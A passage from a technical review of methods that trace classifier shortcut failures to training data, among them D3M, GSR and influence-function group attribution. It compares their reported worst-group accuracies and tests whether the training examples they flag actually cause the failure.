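As the worst-performing group improved, the other groups lost accuracy overall. On CelebA-Age, the average of the four group accuracies rose from 78.0% to 81.1%, a total gain of about 12 points across the groups. The group with the lowest accuracy under standard training gained at least 19 points, so the other three must have lost more than six points combined. The same calculation for hair colour gives a combined loss of about ten points.

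D3M also worked on ImageNet classes that Jain and colleagues sorted into groups by hand, such as strawberries on a plate and strawberries elsewhere. In the four classes with reported results, worst-group accuracy rose by 9 to 30 points, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. Each class has only 50 test images, so the individual gains are rough estimates. Deleting every example with a negative score removed too many here, so Jain and colleagues had to search for the right number to delete.

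### How many examples D3M removes, and which

The CelebA-Age training set has about 40,000 majority examples and 10,000 minority examples, so balancing it by discarding majority examples removes about 30,000 images. To see how far alignment scores could improve on this, Jain and colleagues deleted examples in order of score, starting with the most negative, and retrained at each stage. Worst-group accuracy peaked after about 10,000 deletions.

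*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the conference version of the paper by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, plots this curve against two others, one for deleting images at random from the whole dataset and one for deleting them at random from the majority groups. The majority-group curve is the more demanding comparison, because it tests whether identifying the harmful examples within a group helps more than knowing only which group each example belongs to. D3M needed far fewer deletions than either kind of random deletion. The paper also reports that balancing removes 2.4 times as many examples as D3M. That would put D3M at about 12,500 deletions, and the figure probably refers to the rule of deleting every example with a negative score.

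CelebA has annotations for many attributes besides age and gender, such as eyeglasses and hair colour. Jain and colleagues used them to divide the training set into small subpopulations and averaged the alignment scores in each. The five with the most negative averages were young people with grey hair, young people with blond hair, and old people with a five o'clock shadow, bushy eyebrows or sideburns.

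Most of these people plausibly belong to the majority groups, young women and old men. Grey hair makes a young woman look older than her label, so her gender may be the easier clue. She would then resemble the small dataset's hard majority examples, whose core feature is uninformative.

Deleting all five subpopulations and retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, which is more than half of D3M's 19-point gain. A person can check descriptions of five subpopulations far more easily than a list of 10,000 images, but finding the subpopulations required attribute annotations that few datasets have.

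Jain and colleagues report that many of the images in these subpopulations had labelling errors. The small dataset suggests why errors in the class label would score badly. If an annotator labels a landbird on water as a waterbird, the background matches the label but the bird does not, so the image looks like a majority example with the features (−1, 1). To fit it, the model must push the margin on genuine counterexamples towards −1. Adding one such image to the thirteen examples lowers that margin from −0.091 to −0.375. Deleting it would therefore help almost four times as much as deleting a hard majority example.

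It is unclear how far this explains the CelebA-Age result. The only error the paper describes is platinum blond hair annotated as grey. That mistake is in the extra annotations, which were not used to train the age classifier, so it cannot have contributed to the failure. The paper does not report how many of the errors are in the age labels.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

D3M scores the data once and makes one large change. GSR, the method in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), makes many small changes and recomputes the scores after each one. It keeps the examples and adjusts a weight wᵢ for each, and it uses the images with group labels only as a target.

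The problem has two levels. The inner level is ordinary training on the weighted examples, and the outer level looks for the weights that minimise the loss on whichever group the trained model serves worst:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{g}\ R_g\big(\hat\theta(w)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here R_g is the average loss on the target images in group g, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. To improve the weights by gradient descent, one has to know how R_g changes when one weight changes, including the effect of retraining. The influence function gives this derivative:

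$$\frac{dR_g}{dw_i} = -\nabla R_g(\hat\theta)^\top H_w^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

where H_w is the Hessian of the weighted loss. The size of wᵢ does not appear as a factor, so an example whose weight has dropped to zero still gets a meaningful score and can regain its weight later.

For a whole network, this formula is only an approximation. GSR avoids the problem by freezing everything except the last layer, which is a linear classifier whose usual loss is convex. Adding a penalty of strength λ on large weights raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian to at least λ. The loss then has exactly one minimum, the Hessian has an inverse, and the formula is exact.

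Freezing the network also makes the Hessian small. Storing the full Hessian of ResNet-50, the image network in these experiments, would take about two petabytes of memory. Methods that avoid storing it take 3.6 to 18 hours for a single update of the weights on Waterbirds. With only the last layer, all 100 updates took less than five minutes.

GSR begins by setting aside a random tenth of the training data and training a network on the rest in the standard way. This separation is essential, because a large network fits the examples it has trained on almost perfectly, and reweighting them would then hardly change the last layer. GSR also splits the validation set into two halves, one that serves as the target and one for choosing the final model. It then repeats the following steps:

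1. Refit the last layer on the set-aside examples with their current weights.
2. Measure the loss of each group in the target half, and multiply the group's importance by a factor that grows exponentially with this loss.
3. Compute each set-aside example's influence on each group's loss, and add these up according to the groups' importance.
4. Lower the weights of examples that raise the combined loss, and raise the weights of those that reduce it. Set negative weights to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
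5. Keep the new last layer if it has the best worst-group result so far on the other half of the validation set.

The second step sets the importance of each group, as D3M's temperature formula does, but that importance accumulates over the updates. If a repair for waterbirds on land begins to harm landbirds on water, the next updates give the landbirds more weight.

GSR also avoids the error that influence functions make on large changes such as deletions, because it works in small steps, refitting the last layer and computing new derivatives after every update.

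### How well reweighting works

Qiao and colleagues compared GSR with other methods by worst-group accuracy, again in per cent. They ran GSR five times on each dataset:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 | 60.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
| MAPLE | 91.7 | 88.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 79.1 |
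| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

GSR has the highest average, even though Group DRO uses group labels for the whole training set. GSR leads DFR by one point on average, and almost all of that lead comes from MultiNLI. The two methods tie on Waterbirds, and DFR is ahead on CelebA. Results varied little between the five runs, but all five divided the training data the same way, so the spread doesn't include variation from how the data is divided.

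The Waterbirds figure is remarkable because GSR used so few counterexamples. A random tenth of the training set contains 24 on average, including five or six waterbirds on land. With suitable weights, these were apparently enough for GSR's last layer to perform as well as DFR's, which was refitted on a validation set with 133 waterbirds on land.

MAPLE, an earlier reweighting method, estimates influence by the inner product of two gradients, omitting the inverse Hessian. When Qiao and colleagues simplified GSR in the same way, its average fell from 82.5% to 79.4%, and its Waterbirds result fell by more than five points. The inner product ignores how a change in the weights would affect the loss on the rest of the data. In the thirteen-example dataset, it gives every easy majority example a score of exactly zero, although deleting one changes the margin on the counterexample.

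Reweighting with a poor approximation of the Hessian can work worse than leaving the Hessian out. Qiao and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits with a network of about 5,000 parameters, small enough that they could reweight the data for all layers at once. Doing so gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% with an accurate Hessian, 91.9% without the Hessian, and 80.2% with a rough approximation, which was slightly below standard training. Reweighting for the last layer alone gave 91.2%. Reweighting for the whole network may therefore be better in principle, but the accurate version took about 80 times as long even on this tiny network.

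The gains in worst-group accuracy came at the expense of mean accuracy, shown here in per cent:

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | GSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| CelebA | 95.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 | 87.2 | 85.9 |

On MultiNLI and CivilComments, GSR beats DFR on the worst group but has lower mean accuracy. Part of its advantage may therefore come from giving up more mean accuracy in exchange for worst-group accuracy. The reweighted model would be the better choice if the minority groups become common, but if the groups keep their training proportions, its mean accuracy on MultiNLI would be three points lower than with standard training.

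### What the learned weights look like

GSR raised the total weight of the minority groups on all four datasets, and on Waterbirds it lowered the weight of landbirds on land. The weights that produced the best model were still unequal across groups. Weights also varied widely within each group. Most majority examples had weights near zero, while minority examples had weights ranging from small to very large.

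On Waterbirds, the five images with the largest weights all came from minority groups, and the five with the smallest all came from majority groups. One highly weighted waterbird stood in front of a background with features of both land and water, which the dataset labels as water. A method that balances groups by label would treat this image as a majority example, but GSR gave it a large weight because it improved the target.

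The variation within groups suggests but does not prove that some examples matter more than others, because many different sets of weights could produce nearly the same last layer. One could test this by shuffling GSR's weights within each group and refitting the last layer, much as Liu and colleagues swapped the examples that Just Train Twice had picked.

Label noise provides better evidence that the individual weights carry information. Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the set-aside data, leaving the target and validation images untouched, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, almost all minority images with flipped labels received weights close to zero, while many correctly labelled ones received large weights. A method that weighted whole groups could not have made that distinction. Flipping a minority image's label makes the label agree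 with the background, so training on that image reinforces the shortcut.

The test was mild in one respect, because the frozen part of the network had learned from clean labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that a different last-layer method lost much of its advantage once label noise affected the whole training process, and did even worse when the wrong labels were concentrated in minority groups. GSR could face the same difficulty, since its weights cannot repair features the network learned from wrong labels.

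GSR computes exact scores, but only for the last layer and the tenth of the data that trains it. On Waterbirds, the network learned its features from the other 4,316 images, which GSR does not score. Tsoy and Konstantinov found shortcuts spread over the whole network, so some of the examples responsible for a failure may be among these unscored images. D3M covers the whole training set and all layers, but its scores are approximate.

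### Related methods from fairness research

Fairness researchers have used influence functions for a closely related problem, in which a sensitive attribute such as gender defines the groups. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) looks for weights on the training examples that equalise a model's true positive and true negative rates across two groups. These rates change in steps, as accuracy does, so FairIF first replaces them with smooth approximations. It then uses influence functions to choose a single set of changes to the example weights, with a penalty that keeps the changes small, and retrains the whole network.

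On CelebA, the gap between the true positive rates for men and women fell from 50 to 31 percentage points, and overall accuracy barely changed. As hoped, FairIF gave more weight to blond men and less to blond women. The penalty keeps the weight changes small enough for a first-order estimate to be reliable, but it probably also limits how much a single round of reweighting can achieve.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares each example's influence on the disadvantaged group with its influence on the advantaged one. One version lowers the weight of all offending examples equally, and another chooses a separate weight for each. In tests with logistic regression on seven tabular datasets, separate weights at least halved the measured unfairness in 19 of 28 combinations of dataset and fairness measure.

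Narrowing the gap in loss between two groups can leave both worse off. If deleting an example would raise the loss by 1 for the disadvantaged group and by 3 for the advantaged one, the version of IFFair with separate weights marks the example as a candidate for a lower weight, because deleting it narrows the gap. A limit on how much overall performance may fall reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. D3M's alignment score would be positive for the same example, because it averages the effects on the groups instead of subtracting one from the other.

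### Why not train on the labelled validation data?

Both D3M and GSR need validation images with group labels. Anyone who has such images could instead train on them, as DFR does. DFR needs one ordinary network and a quick refit of its last layer, whereas D3M needs 100 networks just to compute its scores. On Waterbirds, DFR beats D3M and ties with GSR.

Qiao and colleagues reply that training the last layer directly on the validation set wastes information, because the layer learns only from that set, which may be small, and ignores the far larger supply of data without group labels. If the group-labelled examples are used only to set the weights of other examples, the model still learns from those other examples. Results on MultiNLI and on MetaShift, a dataset in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, fit this argument. On MetaShift, GSR reached 78.2% accuracy on the worst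 group and DFR reached 71.4%, though GSR's results varied by about four points from run to run.

In another experiment, Qiao and colleagues removed all minority examples from the data that train the features, then compared the two ways of using the labels. DFR was slightly better on Waterbirds (89.1% against 87.8%), but GSR was clearly better on MultiNLI (74.2% against 66.9%).

The distinction between steering and training is also not sharp, because both pass information from the labelled images to the final classifier. GSR has one adjustable weight for every set-aside example, so it can closely fit the target images. Qiao and colleagues found that it overfits when the same images serve as both target and validation set, so they split the validation data in half.

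The objection is therefore strong for someone who only wants a better classifier, especially when the validation set has many minority examples. It is weaker for someone who wants to know what in the training data caused the failure, because DFR replaces the last layer without examining the original training data. D3M's developers used it to find particular subpopulations and labelling errors that they could inspect. Left unaddressed, these would also affect the next model trained on the same data.

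That defence assumes that the scores identify the causes, which good worst-group accuracy after retraining is not enough to establish. Jo and colleagues, for example, obtain useful weights without measuring influence. Their method, POTER, builds a reference set from the labelled validation images, in which minority groups have a large share. It then matches the training data to this reference set so that the total squared distance between the matched images' features in a pretrained network is as small as possible. Training examples get more weight if they reduce this minimum distance and less if they increase it.

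The calculation takes seconds and needs no preliminary model trained on the task. Jo and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy to date on standard benchmarks, including tests with wrong labels concentrated in minority groups. Yet POTER's weights reflect only how well an example matches the reference images, and similarity does not reliably indicate which examples caused a failure. If such weights can repair a model, a successful repair by D3M or GSR does not show that the examples they identify caused the failure.

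## Whether the examples named by the scores cause the failure

The most direct way to test whether a set of training examples causes a failure is to delete them, retrain, and compare the result with that of deleting the same number of random examples. Each of these removal tests takes several training runs, so most work on attribution relies on the scores instead. Each score describes the effect of deleting one example, so attribution methods add the scores to estimate the effect of deleting many.

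### Adding up single removals

In the thirteen-example dataset, with its six easy and six hard majority examples and one counterexample, the addition goes badly wrong. Deleting one hard example raises the margin on the counterexample by 0.074, so deleting all six should raise it from −0.091 to +0.353. It actually rises to +1, because the model can then fit the remaining seven examples exactly with the core feature alone. The table gives the margin after three such deletions:

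| Deleted examples | Predicted from influence estimates | Predicted from single removals | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hard | +0.306 | +0.353 | +1 |
| Six easy | +0.008 | +0.026 | +1 |
| All twelve | +0.405 | +0.470 | +1 |

The second row is more worrying because each easy example looks almost harmless by itself, yet deleting all six of them repairs the failure as completely as deleting the hard examples. Two weights can fit two kinds of example exactly but not three, and the resulting error is mostly on the rarest kind. Removing either of the common kinds lets the weights fit the remaining two exactly.

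If a easy and b hard examples remain in the training set, the margin on the counterexample is

$$1 - \frac{2}{1 + \frac{1}{a} + \frac{4}{b}}$$

Going from six hard examples to five barely changes 4/b, while going from one to none makes it infinite. Each deletion therefore has a larger effect than the one before, from +0.074 for the first hard example to +0.387 for the sixth. The hard examples are redundant because the remaining ones keep the spurious weight up when one is deleted.

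Statisticians have long known a version of this problem as masking, in which one outlier hides the impact of another, as *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) recounts. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) defines masking as the case where an example belongs to a most influential set of a given size, but a ranking by individual effects would leave it out. The six easy examples above fit this definition because they all rank behind the hard ones, although deleting any other six examples does no better than deleting them.

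One remedy is to delete the top example, refit, score the rest again and repeat. This multiplies the computation by the number of deletions, and it can still miss the best set of examples to delete because it never restores an example deleted early, even one that belongs to none of the best final sets. GSR, the reweighting method, partly avoids this problem because an example whose weight has fallen to zero can regain weight.

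### Group influence on real data

Summing influences has worked better on real datasets than on this toy one, at least for simple models. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of training examples for each, from 0.25% to 25% of the data. They tried to make the sums fail by building many of the groups from similar examples, such as those that share a feature value or strongly influence the same test example. The sums still ranked the groups' effects almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they were often far from the actual effects, and usually too small.

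As with single counterexamples, the underestimation comes from holding the Hessian fixed. For m identical copies of one example, Koh and colleagues derive a correction that is exact for squared loss and approximate for other losses. With squared loss it reads

$$\text{effect on the margin} = \frac{m \times \text{influence estimate}}{1 - m h}$$

where h is the leverage of a single copy. In the thirteen-example dataset, the correction multiplies the sum for the hard examples by 2.75 and the sum for the easy ones by 11, which turns 0.397 and 0.099 into the same 1.091.

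The factor is large when few of the remaining examples point in the same direction as the deleted ones. It can therefore differ widely between groups, and then even the ranking is wrong. Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic data on which this happens, and other data on which the predicted and corrected effects have opposite signs. The high correlations in their experiments therefore depend on the datasets and models used and are not guaranteed in general. Predictions are likely to be inaccurate for a shortcut repair that deletes nearly all of a small subpopulation.

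The study also looked at groups that arise naturally, such as the sentence pairs written by each crowd worker in MultiNLI. Grouping by worker is promising for a dataset whose shortcut comes from the workers' writing habits. The rank correlation between each worker's summed and actual effect was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence.

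A sum can also be close to zero because two large effects cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) took random groups containing 10% of a set of handwritten digits and split each group into two clusters by how its members would move the parameters. They then compared the two clusters' effects on the ten digit classes. On average, these effects were almost unrelated (median cosine similarity −0.03), and in one group that they examined closely, the clusters had opposite effects on several classes. A score for "all landbirds on land" could likewise combine images that strengthen the shortcut with images that weaken it.

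### A correction for interactions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for pairs of examples to the usual sum. The target f in their work is a loss, so lower values are better. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ be the direction in which deleting example i moves the parameters, and let u_S be the sum of these directions over the deleted set S. The estimated change in the target is then

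$$\hat{\Delta}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_S^\top H_f\, u_S$$

where H_f is the Hessian of the target. The first term is the ordinary sum of influences. The second expands into a contribution uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ for every pair in S, which is typically positive when the two deletions change the target in similar ways and negative when they work against each other.

For logistic regression with two labels, each pair's contribution is a product of three factors:

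$$(p_a - y_a)(p_b - y_b)\,\langle x_a, x_b\rangle$$

Here p is the predicted probability of label 1, y is the actual label (0 or 1), and the bracket measures how similar the two inputs are, with a weighting that depends on both Hessians. Similar inputs with the same label give a positive value. They are redundant, so adding the second to a training set achieves less than adding the first. Similar inputs with different labels give a negative value and complement each other. A waterbird and a landbird on the same lake might be such a pair, because together they show that the lake doesn't determine the label.

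Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. Most of their groups consisted of one training example and the 399 others on which the model's output was most similar, which makes redundancy likely. They retrained from scratch without each group and measured the average test loss. In all six settings, the corrected estimate had the highest rank correlation with the true effect, exceeding the plain sum's correlation by up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn, a method that compares gradients at several points during training, also score a group by adding up its members' scores, and they did about as well as the plain sum.

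The cost of ignoring redundancy was plain when they selected training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. From about 270,000 instruction examples, each method chose 13,534 per task:

| Selection method | Average score on seven tasks | Score on school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Summed influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influence with the interaction term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

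Choosing the examples with the best individual scores worked worse than choosing at random. Heo and colleagues had seen the same result in small image models, where choosing by the plain sum gave examples from only a few classes. But these experiments add data, whereas repairing a shortcut involves removing it.

The correction also solves only part of the problem, because it accounts for the target's curvature but still treats the shift in the parameters as a sum. If the target is linear in the parameters, as the margin of a linear model is, H_f is zero and the correction vanishes. The prediction for the six hard examples then stays at +0.306. If the target is the squared error on the counterexample, the correction makes the prediction worse. The error falls from 1.19 with all the data to 0 after the deletion, but the plain sum predicts a fall to 0.32 and the corrected formula a fall to only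 0.48. The interaction term assumes diminishing returns from deleting similar harmful examples, whereas here the returns increase.

The Hessian of the deleted examples is missing in this case. A 2020 correction that expands the parameter shift to second order was unstable on neural networks in Heo and colleagues' tests. Choi and colleagues use a more cautious correction that keeps the predicted directions for two clusters within a group and adjusts only how far the parameters move along each, using the curvature of the deleted examples. The share of variance that their predictions explain (R²) rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a small image network with 1% removed. However, they did not compare their predictions with retraining.

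### What influence functions approximate in deep networks

They compared them with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which comes from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* It describes what happens if one starts from the finished network, pushes it away from fitting one example, and holds everything else in place as far as possible. With θˢ for the finished network's parameters, the new parameters minimise

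$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f_\theta(x_j),\, f_{\theta^s}(x_j)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output on the input x. The first term penalises any change in the outputs on the training set, as measured by D, a Bregman divergence (a measure of distance derived from the loss). For common losses, this term amounts to training on the network's own predictions instead of the labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on example i, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were.

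Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining starts from the initial weights, while influence functions start from the trained network. The second comes from the constant that practitioners add to the Hessian's diagonal, which acts as a penalty on moving far from the trained weights. The third arises because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so part of the change seen after retraining comes from further training. The last two are the errors from using a linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian inexactly. In every network they studied, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. Those three also make up the difference between retraining and the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), so influence functions approximate the PBRF well even where they fail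 to predict retraining.

For five networks trained on handwritten digits, they deleted random examples one at a time and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Continuing from the finished network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
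| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Later work has largely accepted this reading. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF for language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as a way to avoid the original derivation's unrealistic assumptions.

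Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. Using it in place of retraining seems riskier for shortcuts, because someone who cleans a dataset and trains again wants to know whether the new network will learn the shortcut at all. The PBRF starts from a network that already relies on the background, and it penalises changes to the outputs that this reliance produces. Like MAGIC with a late starting point, it also leaves out the early training in which shortcuts tend to form. Deleting many examples is a further problem, since Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation rose sharply with the share of data removed.

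### Variation between training runs

The near-zero correlations with retraining may also be due to chance. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the trained network much less than reshuffling the data does. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They found that common attribution methods could approximate the effect of a deletion well, given enough runs for each one. Bae and colleagues computed their correlations from only 20 deletions per network, so noise may explain part of the mismatch in their table.

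Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the target as a random quantity with a distribution over training runs, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. One can measure this change in several ways:

- Mean influence is the change in the average, which the linear datamodeling score also tests.
- Variance influence is the change in the spread between runs.
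- Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions, meaning how far one would have to shift probability to turn one into the other.

These measures can identify different examples. In a small regression problem, one point had the largest effect on the average prediction and another had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the second point changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more across runs. In another experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance of a prediction but had little effect on its mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

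The spread across training runs matters for shortcuts because a developer deploys one network, not an average. Suppose half of all runs produce networks that classify 40% of waterbirds on land correctly, and the other half produce networks that classify 90% correctly. If deleting some training examples brings every run to 65%, the deletion has no mean influence, but it eliminates the networks with 40% accuracy.

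The same paper justifies influence functions without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. Differentiating through the whole training run, as MAGIC does, gives a result that approaches the influence function as training goes on, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof requires, among other conditions, that step sizes shrink over time and that the run settles in a local minimum. In a test on a small regression dataset, the correlation between the two methods' results reached about 0.9. Influence functions thus describe how the end point of each run would shift if an example's weight changed slightly. This helps deal with randomness between runs, but it doesn't justify the assumption that the effects of individual examples add up.

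In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) question whether scores for single examples mean much on very large datasets. A stable learning algorithm, which designers want, produces nearly the same model when any one example is removed from training. Ley and colleagues propose scoring groups of similar examples instead, which needs one gradient per group and ran 10 to 50 times faster in their experiments. For influence functions, though, a group's score is still the sum of its members' scores, so the benefit of grouping is speed.

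### A removal test with recorded shortcuts

Whatever the scores approximate, a removal test determines whether the examples they name cause the failure for a given dataset and training procedure. *From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on synthetic data with known shortcuts. The model is a tabular foundation model, a network that receives a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the others without further training. It learns to do this from thousands of synthetic prediction tasks. The program that generates each task records whether the task contains a shortcut, missing values, a confounder, or a shift between the labelled and unlabelled rows.

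Bouadi and colleagues generated a fixed set of 5,000 tasks, trained a small model, NanoTabPFN, on them, and tested it on 22 real datasets. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. They scored every task with influence functions, TracIn, TRAK, and the similarity of the model's internal representations. After deleting tasks, they retrained from scratch with the same number of updates. As a control, they used four random deletions of equal size.

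When they deleted the 250 tasks with the highest influence scores, 5% of the total, the mean ROC-AUC fell by 0.013. Random deletion lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Deleting twice as many top tasks lowered it by 0.012, no more than before, although a sum of positive scores would predict a larger drop. The other methods did worse:

| Method | Drop after deleting the top 10% | Excess over random deletion | Excess within shortcut tasks | Shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to base rate |
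|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 1.60 |
| TracIn | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 1.81 |
| TRAK | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.10 |
| Representation similarity | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.002 | 1.00 |

The fourth column comes from a stricter test. Bouadi and colleagues added shortcuts to the evaluation as well and scored the training tasks for performance under that condition. They then deleted only tasks that carry a shortcut, choosing them either by score or at random. Since every deleted task carries a shortcut, any difference between the effects of the two deletions must come from the ranking or from chance. The D3M experiment that deleted random images from the majority groups used the same kind of control.

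The paper's abstract reports a drop of 0.043 for targeted deletion and 0.016 for random deletion, a difference of 0.027. The table in the paper gives the difference as 0.030. The discrepancy is too large to come from rounding, and the paper does not explain it. With either figure, knowing which tasks carry a shortcut accounts for a bit more than a third of the drop, and the ranking accounts for the rest. The discrepancy matters more for the comparison between methods. Influence functions lead TracIn by 0.007 using the table but by only 0.004 using the abstract, and random deletions in the first test varied by about that much.

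A drop in ROC-AUC means that the deleted tasks had been helping. The top-ranked shortcut tasks therefore supported the model's performance when shortcuts were present, perhaps by teaching it to cope with them. The experiment shows that influence scores can identify tasks that matter, but it does not show that deleting the tasks identified as causing a failure fixes it. The closest evidence comes from the first test, which deleted the 250 lowest-ranked tasks, after which ROC-AUC rose by 0.003, well within the random variation. The D3M curve on CelebA-Age remains better evidence that deletions can repair a failure, though it covers a single dataset.

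### Carrying a shortcut and causing reliance on it

TracIn ranked more shortcut tasks near the top of its list than influence functions did, but deleting its top-ranked tasks had less effect. If one task in five carried a shortcut, a random list of 250 tasks would contain 50 shortcut tasks, the influence list 80 and the TracIn list about 90. Judged only by the number of shortcut examples found, TracIn would be the better method.

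The difference between their formulas may explain why the two measures disagree. TracIn adds up the inner products between a training task's gradient and the target's gradient at several checkpoints. Tasks with similar shortcuts probably move the parameters in similar directions, so they tend to score high together. Influence functions also multiply by the inverse Hessian, which accounts for the rest of the data. A typical shortcut task then loses much of its score, because many others would teach the model the same thing without it, while an unusual one keeps its score. Deleting a task and retraining also tests whether the remaining data can replace it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) similarly describes the inverse-Hessian correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

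Bouadi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two methods differ in more than the Hessian, since TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints. But the distinction matters in practice because retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers often evaluate attribution methods by planting bad examples and counting how many the method recovers. A method can do well on this test just by recognising what the planted examples have in common.

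Below the top of the list, the scores were only weakly related to which tasks had which property. Using them to separate tasks with a given property from the rest gave an ROC-AUC between 0.55 and 0.62. The scores were fairly reproducible, however. For influence functions, the table reports a rank correlation between scores from different training seeds and checkpoints of 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 after averaging over all tasks with the same property (the introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86). A developer may therefore get slightly more consistent results about which kind of data matters than about which individual examples do.

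The study used only one model, far smaller than commercial ones, and one program generated all the training data. The recorded properties also occur together, so a shortcut task may matter because of its missing values or shifted rows rather than its shortcut. Bouadi and colleagues also tested other combinations of property and behaviour, which gave mixed or inconclusive results. This makes it more likely that chance contributed to the shortcut result, which was the clearest.

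## Whether a few examples or the whole dataset carry the shortcut

A list of the training examples responsible for a shortcut is useful only if it is short enough to act on. On CelebA-Age, D3M had to delete about 10,000 of 50,000 images to reach its best worst-group accuracy, a number between a handful of examples and the whole dataset. Other experiments come out closer to one of these extremes. In some, a small set of examples keeps the shortcut in place, and deleting them repairs the model. In others, so many examples support the shortcut that deleting a chosen set does no more than deleting random ones.

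### One hundred photographs with a line

The clearest evidence that a few examples carry the shortcut comes from Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. They drew a vertical line through 100 training photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set. They then drew the same line through every test image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

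The experiment compared different choices of the 100 photographs. To rank photographs by difficulty, Mulchandani and Kim trained a network on the unaltered data for ten epochs (passes through the training set) and computed its error on each one:

$$\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here p(x) is the vector of predicted class probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This difficulty score is called EL2N. The unaltered photographs contain no line, so the score reflects how hard the core feature is to recognise.

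The network misclassified almost none of the test images when the line was on the 100 easiest photographs, and almost all of them when it was on the 100 hardest. In the easy case, the network learned the line early in training and later stopped relying on it, whereas in the hard case its reliance stayed the same or grew.

The reason is probably the same one that made hard majority examples so harmful in the thirteen-example dataset. Once a network recognises a truck by its shape, its loss on that photograph is close to zero, and using the line would lower it very little. If the truck is barely recognisable, the loss stays high until the network uses the line or memorises the photograph.

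Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment on MultiNLI. They deleted every sentence pair with a negation word, then added "never" to 100 of the remaining contradictions in a training set of 191,504 pairs. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word. Adding it to the 100 easiest contradictions did some harm here, lowering accuracy to 55.2%, but adding it to the 100 hardest lowered accuracy to 1.0%.

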